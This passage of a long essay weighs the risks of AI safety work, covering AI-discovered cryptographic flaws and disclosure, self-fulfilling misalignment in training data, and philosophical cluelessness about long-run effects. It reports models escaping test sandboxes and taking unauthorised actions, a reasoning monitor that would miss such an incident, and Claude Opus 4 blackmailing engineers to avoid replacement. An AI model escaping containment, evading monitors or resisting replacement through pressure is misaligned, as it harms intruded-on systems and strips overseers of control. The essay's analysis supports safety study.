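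Many of the repairs were easy to make, and a few weeks' delay and some engineering time are worth accepting to keep the benefits of testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest to stronger isolation, and added a monitor that can block an action before it happens. It now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise has a solution, and tell the model explicitly what it may not touch.

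These measures won't prevent every escape. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that really was sealed, and some tests need internet access. In a separate test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Monitors can also fail. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. In a 2026 letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office argued that voluntary fixes were not enough and called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

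### True information that helps attackers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. For example, a description of a software flaw helps both the people who need to repair it and the people who want to exploit it. Even a warning with no technical details can give attackers a reason to search for flaws, or frighten the public into doing something harmful.

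On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

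The government had already published two notices on December 2, and they seemed to conflict. In one, three federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Without a clear official account, people speculated. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said everyone should assume that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption might be affected.

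Bitcoin depends on one of those kinds. Its price fell from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to $40,000 early on Saturday, before the companies' statement, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手声明* (2026). With roughly 20 million coins, that is a loss of almost $400 billion in market value. This loss is a poor measure of the warning's harm, because sellers' losses are partly buyers' gains, and a lower price is correct if bitcoin is less secure than people thought. The statement did little to calm the market, as the price rose by about 3% and then fell back by mid-afternoon.

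Whether to withhold details depends on how soon attackers would find the weakness themselves. Suppose repairs take F months if everyone knows the details and s months longer if they don't, and attackers would need R months to discover the weakness alone. Publishing leaves systems exposed for F months, while withholding leaves them exposed for F + s − R. Withholding is therefore safer when

R > s.

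If repairs take 12 months when the details are published and 15 when they are withheld, and attackers need nine months to work out the details themselves, withholding them cuts the period of exposure from 12 months to six. If attackers need only two months, withholding them lengthens the exposure to 13.

In the cryptography case s is probably small, because organisations can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, although the details might help them decide which systems to move first. R may also be short, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months. But both used models that outsiders don't have, and attackers probably couldn't match them in less time than withholding the details adds to the repairs. Withholding the methods therefore looks right, at least for now.

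Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies are right that there is no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief objects that only two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's cryptography fails. Those officials have more than one use for that knowledge, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American systems.

Disclosing flaws works better when nobody yet depends on the flawed system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones. A standard deserves more trust if it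 has survived serious public attacks.

Disclosing accidents has also worked well. Anthropic found its own intrusions only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it used the details OpenAI shared to build new tests. The victims of Anthropic's intrusions could start repairs only after Anthropic told them. A company can describe what went wrong without explaining how to repeat it, which gives other developers most of the benefit at little risk.

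The harm from a disclosure is much harder to measure than the harm from an escaped test, because prices are public but nobody can count the attacks that a warning inspired or prevented. If the agencies and companies had released one consistent statement on December 2, which would have taken almost no effort, investors would have had three fewer days of contradictory notices and rumours, though bitcoin might have fallen just as far.

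### Warnings that become training data

A language model learns to predict text, including text about AI. When someone tells it to act as an AI assistant, its behaviour may reflect how that text describes AI systems. If most of the systems described lie and resist being shut down, the model may be more likely to do so too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The texts that could cause it include science fiction, but also research papers and essays that people wrote to prevent such behaviour.

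Anthropic believes that something like this happened to Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed engineers in some fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. It attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). In *Teaching Claude why*, the company found that the behaviour probably came from the model's early training on text and that later training had failed to remove it, but this doesn't show which texts were responsible.

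Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, each on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. For the third and fourth, they added to ordinary text millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in the documents for the third version and well in those for the fourth.

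The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The others came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
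|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models were then trained as assistants and tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model first trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model first trained on ordinary text. But the model first trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

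The study shows that text about AI can change a model's answers, but it is weak evidence that safety warnings do harm. The filter removed many kinds of writing about AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing warnings. The extra bad examples had no effect on scenarios without matching documents. The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. The tests had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

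OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, on some of the same documents and then trained it to reason. The good and bad documents had the expected effects on questions like those in the original study, but the effects were smaller. They mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks, where the model trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better. OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of these documents and added them after the main stage of training, so the effects might have lasted if it had used more documents or added them earlier.

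AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining text does, and that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean". The project has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes scenarios of AI catastrophe, one of which inspired a question in Tice and colleagues' test. Its point about scale is still persuasive, because raising misaligned answers by six percentage points took about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples. If the effect were proportional, a 50,000-token essay would add about 0.00005 points. An essay might matter more if it were widely copied, or if it described a particular model by name, because that model's successors could identify with it.

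One reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from its early training when it meets a situation that later training didn't cover. Anthropic's experience fits this objection, since its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 was overwhelmingly ordinary chat, and the blackmail appeared when the model was acting as an agent. An AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably face many unfamiliar situations, so a small effect in today's tests doesn't rule out a larger one later.

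In Tice and colleagues' study, adding good examples worked better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Adding examples is also convenient because developers can do it near the end of initial training. Models given the examples only in the last 1% of that training chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after training as assistants, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. The examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four points, while filtering lowered them by about one.

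Anthropic reports a similar benefit from documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI. Training on both cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Models that started out better aligned also stayed better aligned than the others through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's experiment included no safety training, which may be why its gains faded while Anthropic's lasted.

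The effect of good examples is easy to undo, however. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose crews for imaginary trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about following a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. The model followed the charter 90% of the time when the charter conflicted with profit. When the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. A model trained on text about maximising profit was also easy to redirect, which suggests that any harm from training on text about bad AI may be just as easy to undo.

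Developers can measure this harm in small models. Each version that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Developers can't yet be confident that the results apply to the largest models, but adding good examples takes few enough resources to be worth doing anyway, and it doesn't require anyone to stop writing about the danger. Filtering makes most sense for the few texts whose details could help a misaligned model, such as descriptions of how developers monitor its reasoning. Removing all discussion of misalignment would leave a model less able to help with safety research.

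## The argument that long-run effects leave us clueless

The routes to harm described so far mostly take years or decades, and people have already thought of them. But many people working to prevent an AI catastrophe hope to improve the whole of the future, which could last for millions of years and depend on things nobody has imagined. Some philosophers argue that no one can tell whether a given action does this. They call the problem cluelessness, which means having no justified view about which of two actions has better overall consequences. If they are right, total consequences give nobody a reason to work on AI safety or to avoid it.

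### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman published an influential version of the argument in 2000. His target was consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Adolf Hitler is one of her descendants, so he would not have been born if Richard had killed her too.

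Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, far more than the number of people alive then, so the same people must fill many of them. Shiller concludes that most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were Hitler's ancestors. Sparing almost any of those people would have had the same result as sparing Angie.

Much smaller acts also change who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and delays other people in turn.

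Lenman concluded that the consequences people can foresee are a tiny part of the total. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* gives the rest of his argument. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because the Holocaust too changed who would exist for the rest of history. But everyone can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false. Rejecting it doesn't remove the difficulty, though, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences.

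### Whether distant effects fade or cancel out

The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an action fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks this is wrong, because an action affects the identities of more people in each successive generation.

She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an action has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average size of the imbalance between good and bad grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Most of the effects cancel, but the remainder soon exceeds the benefit of helping one person across a road.

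Shiller defends fading on different grounds. If the world contains genuine chance, an action changes the probabilities of many possible futures. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and the deck is then shuffled fairly, that card is no more likely than any other to be drawn next. Similarly, after two thousand years of chance events, the probability of someone like Hitler may have been about the same whether or not Richard spared Angie. Shiller measures an action's effect by how much it shifts the probabilities of broad outcomes, such as a genocide in the next century. He expects most everyday acts to shift them only a tiny amount.

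This is a good reason to think that history doesn't depend on which cereal someone buys. It applies less well to actions that push many chance events in the same direction, as founding an AI laboratory might. A tiny shift can also matter a lot if the stakes are high enough.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks Lenman's objection is too mild. Suppose the person who helped the old woman had gone to the pub instead. Hájek denies there is any fact about the exact millisecond they would have arrived, and so about which children would have been born. On this view, there is no truth about which act would have had the better consequences, even for someone who knew everything. The obvious remedy is to compare actions by their expected value, which requires only probabilities.

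### Simple cluelessness

Greaves argues that we can still use expected value to choose in cases like the old woman's. Helping her might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the next century, but walking past seems just as likely to, so this possibility cancels out when we compare the expected value of the two choices. That leaves the foreseeable effects, which favour helping. Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for such cases, where we can tell which act has the higher expected value even though we can't know which will turn out better.

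Her reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities that their evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman and many other philosophers reject this principle because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and knows nothing about the colour of its cover. The probability of red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and black.

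Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions. People rely on something like it when they give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and doctors rely on it when they interpret medical trials. Nobody knows how to state the restrictions, but she thinks the principle clearly works in the case of the old woman, since the two sets of stories match exactly. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

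### Complex cluelessness

In other cases the stories don't match. Greaves calls a choice between two actions complex cluelessness when it meets three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first action would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think the same of the second action.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

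Her example is giving people bed nets to protect them from malaria. Charity evaluators count the children whose lives the nets save, but not the effect on population size, which may matter more. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, describes how unclear this effect is. When fewer children die, parents have fewer children, and studies disagree about whether this cancels the effect on population. If the population does grow, it may strain the environment more but also produce more inventions. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

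These reasons can't be paired off symmetrically, because arguments that the world has too many people differ in content and evidence from arguments that it has too few. Giving each side a probability of exactly 50% would be as arbitrary as giving one side 60%.

Work on AI risk has the same structure. Safety research may make a catastrophe less likely, but it may also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems or encourage developers to take more risk. These effects are systematic and have different causes, so symmetry gives no reason to expect them to cancel out. The rough conversions in the earlier sections, such as the value of a year of preparation, were attempts to weigh them. Anyone who thinks those figures are arbitrary faces complex cluelessness even when considering only this century.

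### Imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule

One way to avoid arbitrary figures is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why this might be reasonable. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is one third, but the proportion of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds. Someone who assigns black a probability of one third treats this urn the same as one known to hold 30 black balls, although they have much less evidence about it.

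A person with a set of distributions has a set of expected values for each action, and needs a rule for comparing them. Under the maximality rule, action A is better than action B only if

expected value of A > expected value of B

under every distribution in the set. An action is permissible unless some alternative is better than it in this sense.

Suppose a project gains one unit if it succeeds and loses one if it fails, and that any probability of success from 45% to 60% is reasonable. Its expected value then ranges from −0.10 to +0.20. Philosophers call the project and doing nothing incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Neither is better because the project's expected value is negative at some reasonable probabilities and positive at others. If they were equally good, a bonus of 0.01 would make the project better than doing nothing, but with the bonus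 the range is −0.09 to +0.21, which still includes negative values.

The maximality rule can permit people to pass up a guaranteed profit. Mogensen discusses an example by the philosopher Adam Elga involving two bets offered in quick succession. One pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The other pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Suppose the person's probabilities for the claim range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of the first bet then ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of the second from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Because each range includes losses as well as gains, the rule permits the person to decline each bet in turn and end up with nothing.

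The alternatives have problems too. One judges every action by its lowest expected value across the set of distributions, which Mogensen considers far too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. Another permits an action only if at least one distribution makes it the best available. This forbids the common and arguably reasonable preference for bets with known odds that people show in Ellsberg's urn problem. Mogensen thinks the maximality rule is plausible enough that nobody should rely on conclusions that contradict it, though he doesn't insist that it is correct.

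Greaves considers the same rule, which she calls the liberal criterion, and doubts that it explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. If all the options are permissible, a person can just pick one, as between two identical bales of hay. She thinks a more promising explanation is that there is no settled fact about which options are permissible. She also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can meet her three conditions, and most people learn to live with that. Donors' discomfort may therefore have some other source, or be excessive.

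### Mogensen's comparison of two charities

Mogensen uses the maximality rule to argue that someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a child with a critical illness. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saved the life of a young child for about $4,500.

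His reason is that the long-run effects of either donation could outweigh everything else. He cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who allowed for the possibility that humanity's descendants will spread to the stars. In that calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. This is a change in probability of 10⁻²⁰, which Shiller gives as an example of a shift too small to count as a massive effect. Even if the effects of most acts fade, as Shiller believes, the remaining effects could still dominate a calculation like Bostrom's.

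Preventing malaria deaths affects population, economic growth and the environment, each of which could change the risk of extinction very slightly in either direction. If bed nets are a little worse for that risk than the day as Batman's sidekick under some reasonable probability distribution, the maximality rule ranks neither option above the other.

Mogensen expects the same to be true of efforts aimed directly at the long-term future, including work on AI. Such work at least targets what matters most in his calculation, but there is no good evidence that it succeeds, and he sees no prospect of getting any. People therefore have to rely on intuition, which has a poor record on questions whose answers they can check.

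Adding more options can change the result. If bed nets look bad because they lead to overpopulation, then family planning programmes should look better than granting wishes. This could exclude Make-A-Wish under the rule that permits only actions that are best on some distribution, because some other project might directly address whatever worry there is about bed nets. Similarly, someone who thinks a safety project does harm by speeding up AI has a reason to support slower development rather than do nothing. But this works only if the alternative addresses the worry without causing further problems, which may be just as hard to establish.

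Mogensen admits he can't prove that a reasonable set of distributions must be wide enough to support his conclusion. He appeals to intuition because philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide such sets should be. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, and says only that he doesn't know how to defend them.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss reasons that people already know about but cannot weigh. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds the reasons that nobody knows about. Unawareness means failing to conceive of some possible consequences at all, or conceiving of them only in coarse outline. His argument, in summary, runs as follows:

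1. Anyone who wants to do the most good impartially has to compare the effects of actions on everyone, however distant in space or time.
2. People can picture most of those effects only as coarse hypotheses, such as "misaligned AI takes over".
3. There are other important possibilities that nobody has conceived of.
4. The considerations that people have discovered may be a biased sample, and nobody knows how strong the bias is or which way it runs.
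5. The evidence therefore permits such a wide range of expected values that, for almost any two actions, each comes out ahead under some reasonable distribution.
6. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

It follows that almost all actions are incomparable from an impartial point of view, including working on AI safety and doing nothing about it.

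A coarse hypothesis, such as an AI takeover, is hard to evaluate because it covers very different futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI that takes over will either fill space with worthless machinery (value 0) or create vast numbers of happy minds (value 1). If any probability from 10% to 70% is reasonable for the happy minds, the expected value of a takeover is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. DiGiovanni would break up every hypothesis in this way and calculate an action's expected value under each reasonable probability distribution, which gives a range of values.

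Breaking the future into finer categories doesn't solve this in practice, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of questions used to define them. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and thirty produce more than a billion. People can think about only a few of these questions at once, so each category they use still contains a mixture of good and bad futures.

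A catch-all hypothesis covers the possibilities that nobody has conceived of. These may not favour each side equally, because people come across new considerations through their interests, reading and communities, so what they have found so far may not be representative. Suppose a safety researcher knows of ten considerations of equal weight, seven of which favour a project. If people are three times as likely to notice a favourable consideration as an unfavourable one, only about 44% of all considerations are favourable. If the bias is equally strong in the other direction, about 88% are. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of a bias is no reason to assume that it averages out to zero.

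He doesn't extend these doubts to everyday decisions. Someone choosing a present for a friend is also unaware of many things, but they have chosen presents before and know roughly what matters. Nobody has that kind of experience of shaping the distant future. He also allows that someone who accepts his argument can still have other moral reasons to keep promises, look after their family and refuse to hurt people.

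The fifth step is the weakest. It is easy to agree that the range of expected values should be wide, but much harder to show that it must include both positive and negative numbers. DiGiovanni quotes a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of beliefs contains even one distribution on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. Neither side has a method for deciding which distributions are reasonable, so both have to rely on judgement, as Mogensen did.

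The post *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* says that DiGiovanni's argument has received little public response and no definitive critique. Some of the replies offer other ways to choose, such as bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences that one cannot compare.

### A technical safety programme as a worked case

DiGiovanni applies his argument to a programme of technical work intended to stop AI systems from taking control away from humans. He assumes that one of four kinds of future will soon be locked in, meaning that nobody will be able to change it afterwards. Rogue AI might control the future, or benevolent humans, or malevolent humans. The last category covers everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth settles space. For simplicity, the programme changes only the probability of each future, not how good it would be. Its value is then the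 sum, over the four futures, of

change in probability × value of that future.

The table uses one set of DiGiovanni's estimates and then changes only the value of a future under benevolent humans. The units are arbitrary, and he puts the value of a future under rogue AI between 0 and 1.

| Who controls the future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Contribution if benevolent human control is worth only 0.2 |
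|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Other futures | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both cases the programme lowers the probability of rogue AI by two percentage points, as its backers want, and half of that probability goes to benevolent humans. But it does good in one case and harm in the other. With the other numbers fixed, the programme is worthwhile only if benevolent human control is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of control by rogue AI.

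If either 2.0 or 0.2 must be the right value, the programme has positive expected value when the probability that 2.0 is right exceeds 0.0122 / (0.0058 + 0.0122), or about 68%. DiGiovanni argues that we can't tell from the evidence whether this probability is 60% or 80%, and that averaging the results for 2.0 and 0.2 would only hide an arbitrary choice.

He describes his estimates as wild guesses, and the unfavourable case is strange because it makes a future under benevolent humans less than a third as good as one under rogue AI. Many people would say that humans who produced such a future were not benevolent in any useful sense. For the argument to succeed, the estimate has to be reasonable as well as conceivable. The example does show that judging a safety programme by its total consequences requires a view on how good the alternatives to a takeover would be, and few safety projects try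 to form one.

### Disputes over the value of the future

DiGiovanni thinks people overlook two ways an action can fail to improve the world. It may achieve a goal that turns out not to be good, as in the case above, or it may fail to achieve a good one. To be confident that a project helps, people need to know that the change they want would make the future better and that the project would bring it about without doing more damage elsewhere.

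Preventing an AI takeover is almost certainly good for people alive today, because a takeover might kill all of them. The disputes are about what would happen over the enormous stretch of time afterwards.

People disagree about whether permanent rule by the wrong humans would be worse than rule by AI. Humans can be cruel or vengeful, and a tyrant with advanced AI could keep victims alive to punish them. An AI that was indifferent to people would have no reason to do that. But even bad rulers usually care about some people, while an AI might care about none, and some AI systems might be spiteful. DiGiovanni puts the value of a future under malevolent humans between −0.5 and 0.1, so in most combinations of his estimates such a future is worse than one under rogue AI.

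This matters for safety work because preventing a takeover doesn't determine which humans end up in charge. Suppose the future is worth 0.5 under rogue AI, 1 under benevolent humans and −0.5 under malevolent ones. Moving probability from rogue AI to humans then helps only if more than two thirds of it goes to the benevolent ones. In the earlier arithmetic on regulation, entrenched misrule counted as half as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks misrule is worse than losing control would need a much larger reduction in the risk of losing control to justify the same law.

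Another worry is the near miss, in which researchers almost succeed in giving an AI human values. An AI with alien goals might leave a universe with no conscious beings in it, whereas one with nearly human values might create huge numbers of them but get one crucial detail wrong and make them suffer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indifferent AI produces a future worth 0, a fully aligned one a future worth 1, and a near miss a future worth −10. Research that makes full success ten percentage points more likely and a near miss one point more likely then has no expected benefit.

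A small mistake can reverse a system's goal. In 2019 a coding error at OpenAI flipped the sign of the score used to train a language model, which then learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished, though the error did no lasting damage. Most mistakes in a complicated goal would probably lead to something pointless rather than horrible, so near misses may be rare. But the calculation depends on how rare they are, and nobody knows that.

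The value of the future also depends on whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. If they can, a future run by contented AI might be very good, and preventing it would be a loss. In that case, a future under human control might also depend on billions of AI workers whose suffering people ignore. If AI systems feel nothing, a takeover could leave nobody in the universe to benefit. So people who agree on every technical question can still disagree about how bad a takeover would be.

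DiGiovanni asks whether campaigning for the welfare of digital minds would be good. Such a campaign might prevent atrocities against AI systems and help humans and AI cooperate. It might also make people sympathise with a dangerous AI and give it more freedom, which would help it take over. Which effect is larger depends on how hard it is to identify a mind that can suffer, how much sympathy people would have felt anyway, and whether a powerful misaligned AI would cooperate with humans at all.

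### Whether an action moves its target

Most of the routes to harm in the earlier sections involve efforts that increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Safety research can do this by speeding up AI, and a one-sided pause can do it by handing the lead to a reckless rival. DiGiovanni's case study includes two examples of this kind, in which he holds the value of each future fixed and changes only how the programme affects the probabilities.

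| Estimate that changes | Favourable version | Total | Unfavourable version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the probability of rogue AI control | −0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.005 | −0.0045 |
| Effect on the probability of benevolent human control | +0.0020 | +0.0010 | +0.0004 | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the programme might make rogue AI control more likely, perhaps because it makes companies complacent. In the second row, it reduces the probability of rogue AI control by 0.002 in both versions. All of that probability goes to benevolent humans in the favourable version, but in the unfavourable one four fifths goes to other futures, which in this example are worse than rogue AI. The programme might, for instance, intensify a race that ends in a war with new weapons.

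More research can narrow some of these estimates. Investigators can measure whether a safety method makes a model more capable, or study whether companies became less cautious after a reassuring report. But they can do little to measure the value of a future nobody has seen, so even if a programme reliably changed the outcome it targeted, people would still disagree about what that outcome is worth.

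Incomparability also has odd effects on the choice between projects. Suppose one project is certain to gain a single unit over doing nothing, while another's expected value ranges from −10 to +20, depending on which reasonable probability distribution is used. The first project isn't better than the second, because some of those distributions favour the second by a wide margin. DiGiovanni concludes that knowing a project is clearly positive doesn't settle whether to choose it over one that isn't.

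The same thing can happen when one project affects another. If the safe project hires someone who would otherwise have run the uncertain one, its total effect ranges from −19 to +11. Considered alone, the safe project was clearly better than nothing. Now nobody can say whether it is, even though its only added effect was to stop a project that nobody could show was doing any good.

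## Replies to the cluelessness argument

If the cluelessness argument is right, nobody has an impartial reason to reduce AI risk, so critics have looked for a mistake in every step of the argument. Many of the newest replies come from an essay competition held in summer 2026 by the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism. According to *Announcing*, the competition invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique "decisive enough to move the debate".

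Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays came in. The judges gave ordinary prizes to three of them but did not award the large prize, which remains open, because the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. Persuading the judges would have been hard, since DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton are the argument's leading defenders and had all published work that defends cluelessness or builds on it.

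### Acting on a best guess

The simplest reply is to reject imprecise probabilities. People have to choose something, so they should settle on the single probability that seems most reasonable and act on it. A funder who thinks a project is 55% likely to succeed can then use the ordinary break-even calculation, even if anything from 45% to 60% would also have been reasonable.

DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give a reason for the choice, so picking 55% over 52% is still arbitrary. *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that a workable alternative to acting on a single guess exists and leads to different decisions.

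Someone can accept imprecise probabilities and still deny that the range is wide enough to matter, as Greaves and MacAskill do in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every reasonable probability distribution, which is plausible because the future may contain so many people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, means an expected 100 trillion future lives. A billion dollars would then save 0.001 lives per $100 if it lowered the probability of extinction by only one in ten billion.

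But the same arithmetic applies to backfire. If, on some reasonable distribution, spending a billion dollars raises the probability of extinction by one in ten billion, the expected result is 10,000 lives lost. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, calls Greaves and MacAskill's claim "an unjustified amount of confidence". It gives examples of how efforts to prevent catastrophe could cause one: cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens might help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show only that backfire is possible. Karnofsky's estimate is more damaging to the claim, because someone who puts the odds at worse than 51/49 can hardly call 49/51 unreasonable.

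Another reply is that the argument may be right but makes no difference, because nobody loses by ignoring it if no action is better than any other. Crisford (2026) sets out this reply in *A case for ignoring unawareness* but grants that DiGiovanni has a convincing answer, which is that people's other moral reasons should decide if the impartial case for a project fails. A researcher who breaks promises or neglects a sick parent for the sake of safety work gives up a lot by ignoring cluelessness, while one who enjoys the work and harms nobody by doing it gives up little.

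*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world. People who gave up every belief they couldn't prove to a sceptic would have almost none left. DiGiovanni answers appeals of this kind by arguing that nobody can simply see which action has better total consequences, because that depends on weighing the consequences against each other. The comparison is strongest for actions that seem obviously good, such as saving a child, and much weaker for AI policy, where well-informed people disagree about what would help even over the next decade.

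West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, tries to calculate how likely it is that further thought would reverse a judgement. West argues that people often know the relevant facts but haven't worked out what follows from them, like a chess player who sees every piece and still misses a threat. Suppose someone currently thinks that one action is better than another by v, and expects the square of all further changes to that estimate to add up to R. If they can't predict the direction of those changes, the chance that the verdict will eventually flip is at most

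1 / (1 + v²/R).

With v = 3 and R = 1, the limit is 10%. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar idea by searching longer when its preferred move keeps changing.

But R is another number people would have to guess. If any R from 1 to 100 is reasonable, the limit could be anywhere from 10% to 92%. Stockfish's programmers could tune its settings with evidence from chess games, but nobody has observed how a civilisation's long-term future turns out. West admits that the limit may not be small, and that the method doesn't help with facts nobody has learned yet.

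### Extinction and lock-in

Some effects won't fade or become unpredictable. According to Kollin and colleagues, the philosopher Christian Tarsney replies by pointing to lock-in events, which make everything that follows much easier to predict. Examples are human extinction and the creation of a benevolent superintelligence that keeps civilisation flourishing indefinitely.

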